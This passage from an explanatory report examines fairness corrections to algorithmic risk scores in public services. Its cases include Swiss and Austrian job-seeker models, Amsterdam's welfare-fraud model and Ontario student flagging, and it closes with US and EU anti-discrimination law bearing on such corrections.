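|---|---|---|
| Highest 10 per cent | +3 | −6 |
| Highest 25 per cent | +7 | −12 |
| Middle 50 per cent | −3 | +23 |

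Both differences change sign when support goes to people in the middle of the distribution, where the scores of non-Germans are concentrated. An agency would have to move places to non-Germans under the first two policies, and away from them under the third, to equalise shares by nationality. The differences by nationality were smaller among people with a high-school diploma but had the same signs.

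The type of model also mattered. With an ordinary logistic regression, the difference by nationality in the top 25 per cent was +1 point instead of −12. Training only on data from 2015 had a much smaller effect.

The study did not estimate programme effects, so these results don't show which policy would lead to fairer outcomes. The recorded rate of long-term unemployment was about 2 percentage points lower among non-Germans, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they need less help, because a spell in these records can end when someone stops contacting the employment service without having found work. An agency that treated the recorded rates as a measure of need could therefore underestimate the need of any group whose members often leave the register without a job.

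### Amsterdam's welfare model

A correction can also fail because the people an agency assesses differ from those in its training data. This happened in Amsterdam with Smart Check, a model meant to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. Being selected was a burden here because investigators could demand bank statements or visit people at home. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs what happened from the city's code and results.

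The model used 15 features and left out gender and nationality. The city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of people in every group. In a test on past applications, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The city used nationality only to prepare the data, so the final rule was still group-blind. On the test data, the difference by nationality almost disappeared. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry still contains the city's claim that the model treated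 groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Even before the pilot, the correction increased the differences between groups in how often a flag was wrong, as expected given the conflict between fairness criteria. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction increased that likelihood.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although the city had wanted fewer investigations, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating. The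 city ended the pilot that November.

Lighthouse Reports can explain only part of this. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas staff normally flagged about 7 per cent of welfare recipients, so the cut-off was probably too low. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number flagged. The reversal between groups is harder to explain, though part of it may be chance because each group had few applications.

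The correction failed because it was fitted to past cases and did not carry over to new ones. A blind post-processing rule could fail in the same way, because its estimates of risk and group membership also come from past records. Mishler and Dalmasso describe a different failure, in which using a model changes the outcome it predicts. That did not happen here, because investigating an application does not change whether it contained errors.

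Unequal treatment continued after the pilot ended. As the Pulitzer Center article points out, the city went back to caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

### Scarce places and repeated decisions

Two papers from 2026 examine how a shortage of places affects inequality between groups. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) assume that risks follow a normal distribution in each of two groups, with equal spreads but averages that differ by Δ. The agency sees a noisy score, whose accuracy ρ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect ranking. If it selects everyone above a high cut-off t, the ratio between the two groups' selection rates grows roughly in proportion to exp(t × ρ × Δ). Scarcity raises t, so scarcity and accuracy each strengthen the other's effect on this ratio.

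The table applies their model to two groups of equal size with Δ = 0.5.

| Places as a share of the population | Accuracy ρ | Selected in the higher-risk group | Selected in the lower-risk group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4 | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 1 | 32.8% | 17.2% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1 | 7.4% | 2.6% | 2.8 |

Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in American breast cancer records and in the files of 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency, where they lowered accuracy by adding noise to the scores. They suggest that agencies consider creating more places or giving everyone in a broad band of risk the same chance through a lottery.

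The researchers acknowledge that whether the growing ratio is a problem depends on what the agency allocates. If the agency gives useful training to the people at highest risk, a more accurate score sends more of that training to the group that needs it most. The unconstrained score narrowed the Swiss gap in this way.

The ratio of selection rates can also grow while the effect on outcomes shrinks. Suppose that a place on a programme cuts each participant's risk by 10 percentage points and that the ranking is perfect. If there are places for 25 per cent of people, selection rates differ by 15.6 points and the outcome gap narrows by about 1.6 points. If there are places for only 5 per cent, the ratio is higher, but the rates differ by 4.8 points and the gap narrows by about 0.5. When places are scarce, access therefore looks more unequal, and adjusting the scores can do less to narrow the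 outcome gap. This fits the Swiss results, where the choice of score mattered much more when the programmes were larger.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares a strict ranking of categories with a system that reserves a fixed share of places for each category. Under a strict ranking, the relative gap between groups can become arbitrarily large as places become scarcer. In the example with 200 people, women get twice as many places as men when there are 90 places, but four times as many when there are 50, because all 50 then go to type A. Reserved shares keep the relative chances of the categories constant as the number of places falls, but they pass over some people at higher risk.

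An agency also makes these decisions repeatedly, and each round can change the next. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) builds on work by Liu and colleagues showing that a lender who keeps imposing statistical parity or equal opportunity can widen the gap between groups. In the model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. If a default lowers the score by twice as many points as repayment adds, lending raises a person's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A lender who accepts people below that level to equalise lending rates between groups lowers their scores on average.

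Jabbari and Wang instead require the groups' average scores to be close after each decision. In a single round, this can cost the lender almost all its profit, even if the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds, the lender can keep the loss small relative to its profit by investing in people who are not yet profitable but whose scores are likely to improve.

An employment service could similarly accept a less effective assignment now if training improved people's later prospects. But the model assumes that people who are not selected keep the same scores, whereas a job seeker's prospects may worsen while they wait. Dropping out of a course also may not harm a job seeker the way defaulting on a loan harms a borrower.

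### When equalising would narrow the gap

Equal shares help the worse-off group if, before the adjustment, it gets fewer of the useful places or more of the harmful ones. The Swiss job-search programmes, which had 70 per cent of all places, raised long-term unemployment on average. Suppose the programme in the example with 200 people raised every participant's risk by 3 percentage points. Ranking by risk would send twice as many women as men to the programme and widen the gap between them from 6 to 6.9 points. Equal shares would keep the gap at 6 points, although closing the programme would be better still.

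A policy that passes over people at the highest risk can also widen the gap between women and men, even if the programme works. The Austrian-style rule in the example gives places to 30 women and 60 men, so a programme that cuts everyone's risk by 10 points would widen the gap from 6 points to 9. Equalising the shares would bring it back to 6. In the Swiss simulation, the Austrian rule did not widen the gap, probably because its middle band still contained enough women with high scores.

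Equalising shares can also help when a score underestimates the need of the worse-off group, as in the tutoring example. Suppose that 52 per cent of women and 46 per cent of men would become long-term unemployed without help, but the records show that only 44 per cent of women did, because earlier training helped many of them. A score based on these records would tend to favour men, and equal shares would return some places to women. An agency that directly estimated the risk people would face without help could give women more than an equal share.

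## Who gains and who loses when assignments are adjusted

An adjustment can leave the average outcome almost unchanged while making some people better off and others worse off. To find these people, an agency has to compare each person's expected outcome under the old and new rules. Bearth and colleagues made this comparison with the Swiss records. They wanted to know how far they could make programme assignments independent of sex and nationality, the goal of action fairness, without lowering employment.

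### From programme scores to a small tree

They first estimated how many months each person would work in the 31 months after the programme began, under each option. This estimate is the person's programme score for that option. The options were vocational training, computer courses, language courses, employment programmes, job-search help (combined with personality training) and no programme. The estimates came from a causal forest, which averages many decision trees to estimate how programme effects vary between people. It used all the relevant information in the records, including sex and nationality.

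A single small decision tree then assigned each person to a programme based on their age, their earnings before unemployment and whether they had a degree. Bearth and colleagues left out caseworkers' ratings of employability because these are subjective. Each assignment depended on at most three yes-or-no questions in a row, and a computer searched for the tree with the highest average programme score. The results come from 11,860 people whose records were not used to fit the forest or the trees.

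To make assignments more equal, the researchers applied the rank-based quantile adjustment to four groups defined by sex and nationality. They adjusted the programme scores, the three features (age, earnings and degree), or both. Adjusting the scores affects only how the tree is chosen, and the tree still uses each person's actual features. Adjusting the features changes the tree's inputs, so the agency has to know each person's group.

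### How closely programmes followed the group

Bearth and colleagues measured the link between group and programme with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (N(C − 1))).

Here χ² measures how far the numbers in each programme are from those expected if every group had the same shares. N is the number of people, and C is the number of groups or the number of programmes, whichever is smaller. V ranges from 0, for no link between group and programme, to 1, for the strongest possible link. In the example with 200 people and 90 places, ranking by risk gives a V of 0.30, and equal shares give 0.

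| Rule | Reads sex and nationality to decide | Cramér's V | Policy value (months) | Vocational training | Computer courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual assignments | Caseworkers knew both | 0.065 | 14.53 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Best-scoring programme for each person | Yes | 0.097 | 18.17 | 36.9% | 62.9% |
| The same, with scores adjusted | Yes | 0.028 | 18.15 | 37.5% | 62.0% |
| Computer course for everyone | No | 0 | 17.87 | 0% | 100% |
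| Tree with sex and nationality | Yes | 0.459 | 17.91 | 20.1% | 79.9% |
| Tree without them | No | 0.266 | 17.88 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| Tree with scores adjusted | No | 0.248 | 17.88 | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| Tree with features adjusted | Yes | 0.089 | 17.88 | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| Tree with both adjusted | Yes | 0.090 | 17.88 | 18.1% | 81.9% |
| Readable tree, features adjusted | Yes | 0.087 | 17.88 | 13.0% | 87.0% |
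| Readable tree, both adjusted | Yes | 0.077 | 17.88 | 19.2% | 80.8% |

Leaving out sex and nationality weakened the link considerably, but earnings, age and degrees still carried much of the same information. Adjusting the features removed most of the remaining link. The policy value hardly changed, with the best and worst trees differing by about one day of work over 31 months.

Equality reduced the policy value only slightly, partly because tailoring programmes to individuals added little in the first place. Assigning everyone to a computer course has a V of 0 and a policy value of 17.87 months, and even the best tree improves on that by only about a day. The reduction could be larger in a service where the best programme varies more from person to person.

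The final tree's assignments are more equal than the caseworkers'. The caseworkers' V is slightly better only because the formula divides by C − 1, which is 3 for their six options and 1 for a tree that uses only two courses. Without this division, χ²/N is 0.013 for the caseworkers and 0.006 for the final tree.

### Why adjusting the scores changed so little

Adjusting only the scores reduced V from 0.266 to 0.248. Suppose vocational training helps low earners most, and foreign women earn the least. After the adjustment, the estimated benefits have the same distribution in every group, but low earners still benefit most within each group. The best tree therefore still assigns everyone below a certain income to vocational training, a group that includes more foreign women than Swiss men.

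The same adjustment worked well when assignment depended only on the scores. Giving each person the programme with the highest adjusted score lowered V from 0.097 to 0.028. The tree, by contrast, brought age, earnings and degrees back into the decision.

Adjusting the features places the cut-off at the same rank in every group, for example at the 30th percentile of each group's earnings, so the cut-offs in francs differ. The readable version of the tree shows these differences because it first separates the four groups, then uses degree, age and earnings. People under 31 generally go to a computer course. Older people do so only if they earned more than a certain amount, and otherwise go to vocational training. The age limits are similar in all groups, but the rules for earnings and degrees differ substantially, most of all between Swiss men and foreign women. Two people with the same age,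 earnings and degree can therefore get different courses because of their sex or nationality.

Translating ranks back into ordinary units also requires lotteries. Whether someone has a degree is a yes-or-no feature, so a cut-off can fall in the middle of a large group of people with the same answer. If eight out of ten tied people rank below the cut-off, the readable tree gives each of the ten an 80 per cent chance of following the branch for ranks below it.

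Bearth and colleagues also tried partial adjustments, using a weighted average of the original and adjusted values. As they gave more weight to the adjusted features, V fell clearly and the policy value stayed almost constant. Increasing only the weight on the adjusted scores had little effect on either.

Every tree with a V below 0.1 uses the protected attributes. Blind rules could still work, because their selection formula targets equal assignments directly, which none of the blind trees did.

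### The winners and losers

For each person, the change in expected employment is

programme score under the new rule − programme score under the old rule.

Bearth and colleagues compared the readable tree that includes both adjustments with the unadjusted tree that leaves out sex and nationality. They then used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar changes.

| | People | Change (months) | Average age | Earlier earnings (francs) | Women | Swiss | With a degree | Live in a big city |
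|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger loss | 185 | −2.16 | 42 | 25,671 | 54% | 79% | 62% | 30% |
| Smaller loss | 392 | −1.00 | 42 | 27,756 | 58% | 59% | 42% | 24% |
| No change on average | 10,688 | 0.00 | 36 | 43,965 | 43% | 64% | 58% | 20% |
| Smaller gain | 399 | +0.93 | 42 | 27,246 | 52% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Larger gain | 196 | +1.97 | 43 | 28,049 | 58% | 73% | 43% | 10% |

In total, 577 people (4.9 per cent) lose and 595 (5.0 per cent) gain, while the other 90.1 per cent are unaffected on average. The losses add up to about 790 months of work and the gains to about 760, so they nearly cancel out in the policy value.

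Both winners and losers are older and lower-paid than everyone else, probably because young and better-paid people get a computer course under either tree. The adjustment therefore redistributed benefits among people with a weak position in the labour market. Bearth and colleagues add that the people affected are less likely to have a degree, but this is not true of the 185 with the largest losses.

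The adjustment did not clearly favour either sex or nationality. Women make up 57 per cent of the losers and 54 per cent of the winners, while Swiss citizens make up 65 per cent of the losers and 68 per cent of the winners. The clearest difference is in where people live. Big-city residents make up 26 per cent of the losers, compared with 11 per cent of the winners. Winners also had somewhat steadier work histories. An agency that checked only sex and nationality would not notice that the new rule puts people in big cities at a disadvantage.

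These gains and losses are differences between two estimates, and they depend on which assignment rule is used for comparison. Nobody could gain compared with getting their best-scoring programme, and some people would lose. The average person would, however, gain more than three months compared with the caseworkers' actual assignments.

Bearth and colleagues aimed for fair assignments rather than fair outcomes. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) proves that a policy that achieves both may not exist, and that if one does, it is essentially unique.

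### Later employment

People on a course have less time to look for work, so the 31-month total penalises long courses. Bearth and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for months 13 to 24 and for months 20 to 31. The policy values in the table are months of work within each period.

| Tree | V, months 13–24 | Policy value | V, months 20–31 | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sex and nationality | 0.263 | 7.80 | 0.252 | 7.88 |
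| Without them | 0.379 | 7.78 | 0.354 | 7.87 |
| Features adjusted | 0.017 | 7.78 | 0.008 | 7.86 |
| Readable, both adjusted | 0.016 | 7.78 | 0.029 | 7.86 |

In both periods, dropping sex and nationality made the assignments less equal. To see how this can happen, suppose that vocational training suits women who earned less than 30,000 francs and men who earned less than 45,000, and that these are the lowest-paid 40 per cent of each sex. A tree that uses sex can apply both limits and assign 40 per cent of each sex to training. If the tree can't use sex, it has to apply one limit to everyone, say 37,000 francs, and will assign more than 40 per cent of the women and fewer than 40 per cent of the men to training.

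The adjustments almost removed the link and again lowered the policy value by less than half a day. For the last period, the link in the readable tree was small but still statistically detectable. Making the tree readable had slightly strengthened the link, which Bearth and colleagues attribute to the lotteries.

### What limited places would change

All these simulated rules assign everyone to a programme, although 74.5 per cent of people in the records had none. The final tree would need about 58 times as many places on computer courses and 15 times as many in vocational training as there were. Bearth and colleagues left out capacity limits to isolate the effects of fairness and readability.

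Losses could be much larger when places are limited. A person who loses under the Swiss adjustment moves from one useful course to another, but an agency with few places might have to leave that person without a course. However, the number of people who lose a place cannot exceed the number of places, so adjusting a very small programme directly affects few people.

Ignoring capacity can also distort comparisons between methods. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) applied several corrections to data on American incomes, where 23.9 per cent of people had a high income. One correction selected 0.5 per cent of people and another selected 39.3 per cent. Comparing the accuracy of these two corrections would mix up the effect of choosing different people with the effect of choosing more of them.

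Goethals and colleagues also found that corrections often change which members of a group an agency selects. The blind rule in the example with 200 people does this when it moves 25 places to shift a net 15 from women to men. Goethals and colleagues argue that such reshuffling makes sense only if the original scores rank people within a group wrongly, for instance because of biased records. If the order within each group is right, separate cut-offs are enough.

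A simple measure of disruption is the share of people whose decision changes. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) found that, on data about reoffending, this share differed by up to 15 percentage points between methods that were about equally accurate and fair. Post-processing changed the fewest decisions. The measure shows how many people a correction affects, but not how much each gains or loses.

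### Student support in Ontario

A college that buys a prediction system usually cannot change the model, only what it does with the predictions. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied six corrections for this situation, using 168,550 records of new students at a public college in Ontario. The college's system predicts who will finish their studies in the permitted time, and advisers contact the students it flags as unlikely to do so. The researchers trained their own model as a stand-in for the commercial one and tested the corrections on 42,138 students.

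In the study, a "positive" prediction means that a student is expected to succeed, so nobody contacts them. A correction that gives a group more positive predictions can therefore take help away from students in that group who will not finish in time. The next table shows the results for domestic and international students as flags and missed cases, in per cent.

| Correction | Correction reads residency | Flagged, domestic | Flagged, international | Struggling students missed, domestic | Struggling students missed, international | Predictions changed |
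|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.4 | 8.4 | 43.8 | 56.3 | – |
| One tuned cut-off for everyone | No | 20.6 | 8.4 | 49.9 | 56.4 | 942 |
| A separate formula for each group | Yes | 24.4 | 8.4 | 43.8 | 56.3 | 0 |
| Changing uncertain predictions by group | Yes | 28.7 | 7.9 | 38.4 | 58.2 | 1,141 |
| Bias scores | No | 24.4 | 8.8 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 76 |
| Correcting predictions for the smallest group | Yes | 24.4 | 4.4 | 43.8 | 77.3 | 706 |
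| Separate cut-offs that flag about half of each group | Yes | 53.0 | 56.4 | 16.4 | 8.7 | 15,485 |

The two corrections that do not use residency were still part of a system that used group membership. The underlying model had separate versions for domestic and international students, and it used age and gender as inputs.

Two corrections widened the gap they were supposed to close because the researchers' versions treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smallest group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. One correction changed predictions close to the cut-off, in favour of international students and against domestic ones. The other changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The published error rates imply that about 580 of these students were struggling and lost their flag. International students gained only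 in that the system rated them more highly. Those who were struggling were already the most likely to go unnoticed, and even more of them went unnoticed after the corrections.

McConvey and colleagues then reran both corrections, this time treating the group with fewer predicted successes as disadvantaged. One correction changed nothing, but the one for uncertain predictions now narrowed the gap in flagging rates from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points. It missed a smaller share of struggling international students (46.2 per cent) but a larger share of struggling domestic ones (49.9 per cent).

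Chen and colleagues' method of correcting for gender with bias scores caused the largest loss of support. It nearly equalised how often the system wrongly flagged successful women and successful men. But the share of struggling students the system missed rose from 56 to 84 per cent among women and from 41 to 73 per cent among men. About 3,400 of the 4,842 predictions the method changed were for struggling students. McConvey and colleagues call a result like this "fairness theatre", because a published fairness measure improves while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

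The researchers tested only a limited version of the bias-score method. They estimated a student's group from the predicted probability of success alone, although the method can use the student's whole record. This version cannot distinguish between two students who have the same risk but very different records.

The result for separate cut-offs also depends on the researchers' choice to set them so that the system would predict success for half of each group. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, this would leave each adviser with about 100 students to contact. Predicting success for about 82 per cent of each group would have kept the total number of flags roughly unchanged.

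For very small groups, the data cannot show whether a correction helped. Only 42 students in the test were classed as having an unknown gender, a category that combined non-binary students with those whose gender was missing. Three corrections raised the share of this group's successful students whom the system recognised from 66.7 to 72.2 per cent, a difference of one student.

### Young job seekers in Vienna

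Achterhold and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about corrections when they audited AMAS, the Austrian system for sorting job seekers. They rebuilt its version for young adults from published coefficients and applied it to 678 people under 25 who registered in Vienna in 2014. They also trained a new logistic regression on 70 per cent of these people and kept the rest, about 200, for testing. Anyone with a predicted chance of work above 66 per cent counted as having high prospects and would get no support.

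Young women in this sample were 9 percentage points more likely than young men to find work. AMAS exaggerated the difference, putting about 21 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men in the high-prospect group. In the table, "wrongly refused" means people the model placed in that group who did not find work. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Model and correction | Accuracy | High-prospect share, women minus men | Wrongly refused, women minus men | Wrongly refused, overall |
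|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | +19 | +19 | 7% |
| AMAS, equalised odds | 64% | +2 | +4 | 11% |
| New regression | 69% | +30 | +23 | 13% |
| New regression, reweighted training data | 66% | +10 | +9 | 11% |
| New regression, records recoded to hide sex | 64% | +9 | +6 | 19% |
| New regression, fairness constraint in training | 66% | +12 | 0 | 13% |
| New regression, equalised odds | 65% | +3 | +3 | 17% |

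Every correction reduced the gaps between women and men. The equalised-odds correction reads each person's sex, while the other three use sex to prepare the data or train the model. But the audit's inputs included sex and a variable for care duties that could apply only to women, so none of these results shows what a group-blind rule would achieve.

In Achterhold and colleagues' comparisons, accuracy always fell by 3 to 5 percentage points, although they conclude that most corrections improved fairness "without compromising performance". The test included only about 200 people, so a fall of this size could be due to chance, but the true fall may also be larger. AMAS placed only about 20 of these people in the high-prospect group, so a few individuals can change the results noticeably.

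The equalised-odds correction for AMAS narrowed the gap mainly by making men worse off. Before the correction, the model wrongly refused support to about 19 per cent of the women who needed it and almost none of the men who did. The published rates imply that these shares became about 14 per cent for women and 10 per cent for men. Overall, about five more people in need would have gone without support. The audit set no limit on how many people could get help, so nothing in it required making men worse off.

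Reweighting the training data was better for people in need. It more than halved the gap and slightly lowered the overall share of people wrongly refused support, but more people who would have found work anyway would have received support. Achterhold and colleagues could not see whose classification each correction had changed, so unlike the Swiss study, they could not describe who gained and who lost.

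### Why the studies disagree

The corrections in Vienna moved support in the intended direction because they were based on measured differences between women and men. Achterhold and colleagues labelled women the protected group. If a correction had instead given that group more favourable predictions, as two of the Ontario corrections did for the smallest group, more young women would have lost support.

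The number of places matters too. Like Rodolfa and colleagues, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) found that separate cut-offs made selection more equal with a negligible loss of accuracy when the number of places was fixed. The Ontario version of separate cut-offs flagged three times as many students as before, so its poor result is weak evidence about what separate cut-offs do when the number of places stays the same.

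Corrections also reduce accuracy less when the original predictions are weak. *Resource-constrained Fairness* explains that random errors in a model shrink the differences in how well it works for each group, so selecting people from one group in place of people from another loses less accuracy. AMAS ranked a random pair of job seekers with different outcomes correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the Ontario model. The small loss of accuracy in Vienna is therefore partly due to the weakness of the original predictions.

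The researchers judged success differently. Bearth and colleagues emphasised average employment, Achterhold and colleagues looked at accuracy and the gaps between women and men, and McConvey and colleagues asked which students would drop off the advisers' lists. The equalised-odds correction in Vienna nearly closed the gap between the sexes, but it would count as a failure for men who needed support if judged by McConvey and colleagues' standard.

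## When the law allows the attribute to be used

An agency can do three things with a protected attribute: collect it, use it to build or test an adjustment, and read it when deciding a case. A group-blind formula requires only the first two, while separate cut-offs and quantile adjustment require all three. As of December 2026, American law readily lets agencies collect race and sex but severely restricts using them to decide cases. European Union law also restricts deciding cases by group, and it limits the collection and analysis of some attributes, such as ethnic origin.

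### Test scores ranked within racial groups

In the 1980s, American employment offices used a form of quantile adjustment on a large scale. They tested job seekers with the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) and referred those with the best results to employers. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, so the offices converted each score to a percentile within one of three groups: black, Hispanic and everyone else. In one family of jobs, according to a 1989 review by the National Academies, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 were both at the 70th percentile of their groups, so they had the same priority for referral.

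Employers saw these percentiles but not the applicants' groups. The employment office had to know each person's race to calculate them, so the rule was group-aware. The percentiles compared applicants with samples of people who already worked in such jobs. Equal percentiles therefore did not guarantee equal shares among the people who applied.

The review committee considered the conversion scientifically justified, for essentially the same reason that is given for equal opportunity. The test predicted job performance only modestly, and its errors weighed more heavily on minority applicants, because those who would have done the job well were more likely to miss out on a referral than their majority counterparts.

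Two years later, Congress banned the practice with support from both parties. The Wisconsin Attorney General's *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992) quotes the ban, section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The section forbids anyone who selects or refers candidates for jobs or promotions to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out quantile adjustment for such tests.

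The ban's limits were less clear. Wisconsin had a procedure for adding candidates from under-represented groups to the list of people considered for a state job. The state's Attorney General concluded that the ban's wording on cut-offs did not unambiguously prohibit this. Senator Edward Kennedy had described a cut-off as the minimum score a person needs to be considered, which is different from a place on a ranked list.

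Section 106 probably does not apply to a risk score used to decide who gets a training course, because the agency is not using the score to select or refer people for jobs. But other laws do apply. Under the rules set out in the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Affirmative Outreach Requirements* (2026), job-training programmes funded through the main federal workforce law may not discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age, disability, or political affiliation or belief.

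Public agencies must also respect the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. They can classify people by race only if they have a compelling reason and use narrowly tailored means, a test known as strict scrutiny. The constitutional test for sex is less demanding, but the ban in the workforce law still applies. An American training programme that used separate cut-offs or within-group ranks by race would therefore almost certainly break the law, and one that used them by sex would run a high legal risk.

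### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (National Law Review, 2026) explains the two kinds of discrimination that American law distinguishes. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others, whatever the intention. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

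An agency that adjusts scores to correct a disparate impact can face complaints of disparate treatment. In the example with 200 people, ranking by risk gives women twice as many places as men, which men could describe as a disparate impact. If the agency corrects this with separate cut-offs, type B women can complain of disparate treatment.

Since 2025, the federal government has tried to remove the first of these pressures. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible (Federal Register, 2025). That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2025). In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil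 Rights Act that bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes.

The most important change for employment services came on 2 July 2026, when the Department of Labor (2026) withdrew two provisions of its regulations. The first barred organisations that received its money from using methods that had the effect of discriminating by race, colour or national origin. The second allowed, and sometimes required, these organisations to take race into account to overcome such effects. The department argued that the threat of liability pushes organisations into racial balancing, which the Constitution forbids.

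In June 2026, the Justice Department also issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the opinion, people who challenge a hiring practice must identify an alternative that is equally effective for the employer and has less unequal outcomes. If the same standard applied to training places, the best blind rule in the example would not qualify, because it reaches fewer expected cases than ranking by risk. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the White House is now reviewing the EEOC's proposal to withdraw the guidelines.

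None of this changes Title VII, so workers can still sue employers for disparate impact, and some states have stronger laws. HR Dive (2026) reports that former officials warned employers they could break the law by following the executive order. People who are refused a place in a federally funded training programme have fewer options, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under the Title VI regulations.

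Agencies can still collect the data needed to test a score. The National Law Review notes that the Labor Department still expects the organisations it funds to have racial and ethnic data available. The department also says that unequal outcomes can help prove intentional discrimination. Records showing how designers used race to tune a blind rule could therefore become evidence of intent.

### Neutral rules designed to change group shares

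In the United States, the legality of a group-blind formula depends largely on how courts treat a neutral rule that an agency chose for its effect on group shares. In its 2023 ruling on university admissions, the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered applicants' race, but it did not settle how courts should treat such neutral rules. The Court also warned universities not to restore the same system through application essays "or other means". Education Next (2023) interprets this as a warning against neutral policies meant to evade the ruling.

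The ruling still lets universities consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life. In a separate opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that universities can still act against the effects of past discrimination without classifying people by race. *Affirmative Action After SFFA* likewise argues that universities keep important rights to pursue goals such as a diverse student body.

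The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case closer to the dispute about blind rules. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) describes how Montgomery County, Maryland, chooses pupils for four selective schools. Pupils qualify for a lottery by test score, but those from more affluent schools need higher scores. Asian American pupils are concentrated in the affluent schools. A group of parents claims that the county designed its policy to admit more black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian American pupils.

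A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit because Asian Americans still received a larger share of places than their share of applicants. A rule that achieves statistical parity would always pass this test, because it gives each group a share of places equal to its share of the people who could have been selected. The parents object that a government could then set racial targets, meet them and avoid any inquiry into its intentions, as long as it never mentions race in the process. The county describes its policy as a "colorblind lottery".

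The Supreme Court took the case on 19 October 2026 and has not yet ruled. It will decide whether people who say a neutral policy targeted their group must show that the policy harmed the group disproportionately. Modan (2026), in *Supreme Court takes case on K-12 admissions policies*, expects the ruling to settle a disagreement between appeals courts. If the parents win, an agency could no longer rely on equal shares alone to defend a blind rule.

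Defenders of a blind rule can point out that it gives everyone with the same record the same chance, and that it aims to equalise access rather than to harm anyone. Under earlier Supreme Court decisions, a neutral law with unequal effects violates the Constitution only if those effects can be traced to a discriminatory purpose. Justice Anthony Kennedy also wrote in 2007 that some race-conscious measures, such as targeted recruitment of pupils and teachers, were unlikely to require strict scrutiny.

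Critics can answer that the designers of a blind formula do more than hope for a certain result, because they use people's race to tune the formula until the shares match. The Department of Labor considers even a requirement to reach out to "various" racial groups race-conscious, although it favours none of them. By the same reasoning, a formula fitted to racial data would be race-conscious too.

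The rule would be easier to defend if the agency could justify it without referring to group shares. For example, the agency could give priority to people who left school early on the grounds that they benefit more from training. The blind rule in the example has no such justification for lowering type A's score.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU directives apply these definitions to vocational guidance and training, and cover sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but generally not nationality.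 Separate rules protect citizens of other EU countries from discrimination based on nationality, so people from outside the EU have less protection.

An agency that ranks people by risk can defend the unequal shares by arguing that it wants to reach those who need help most. This defence depends on how well the score predicts need, and on whether people with high scores benefit from the programme.

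Separate cut-offs by sex are harder to defend. A type B woman who loses her place to a type B man with the same risk has been treated less favourably because of her sex, which is direct discrimination. Quantile adjustment has the same problem, since two people with the same risk receive different adjusted scores. Under EU law, an agency generally cannot justify direct discrimination by its good intentions.

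An exception for "positive action" allows some advantages for an under-represented sex. In 1995, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men for promotion. In 2000, it accepted another German rule that, in occupations where women were under-represented, reserved at least half of certain training places for them. An agency could use this exception to support giving women more places on a technical course. The exception would be much harder to use for the separate cut-offs in the example, because they move places away from women, the group at higher risk.

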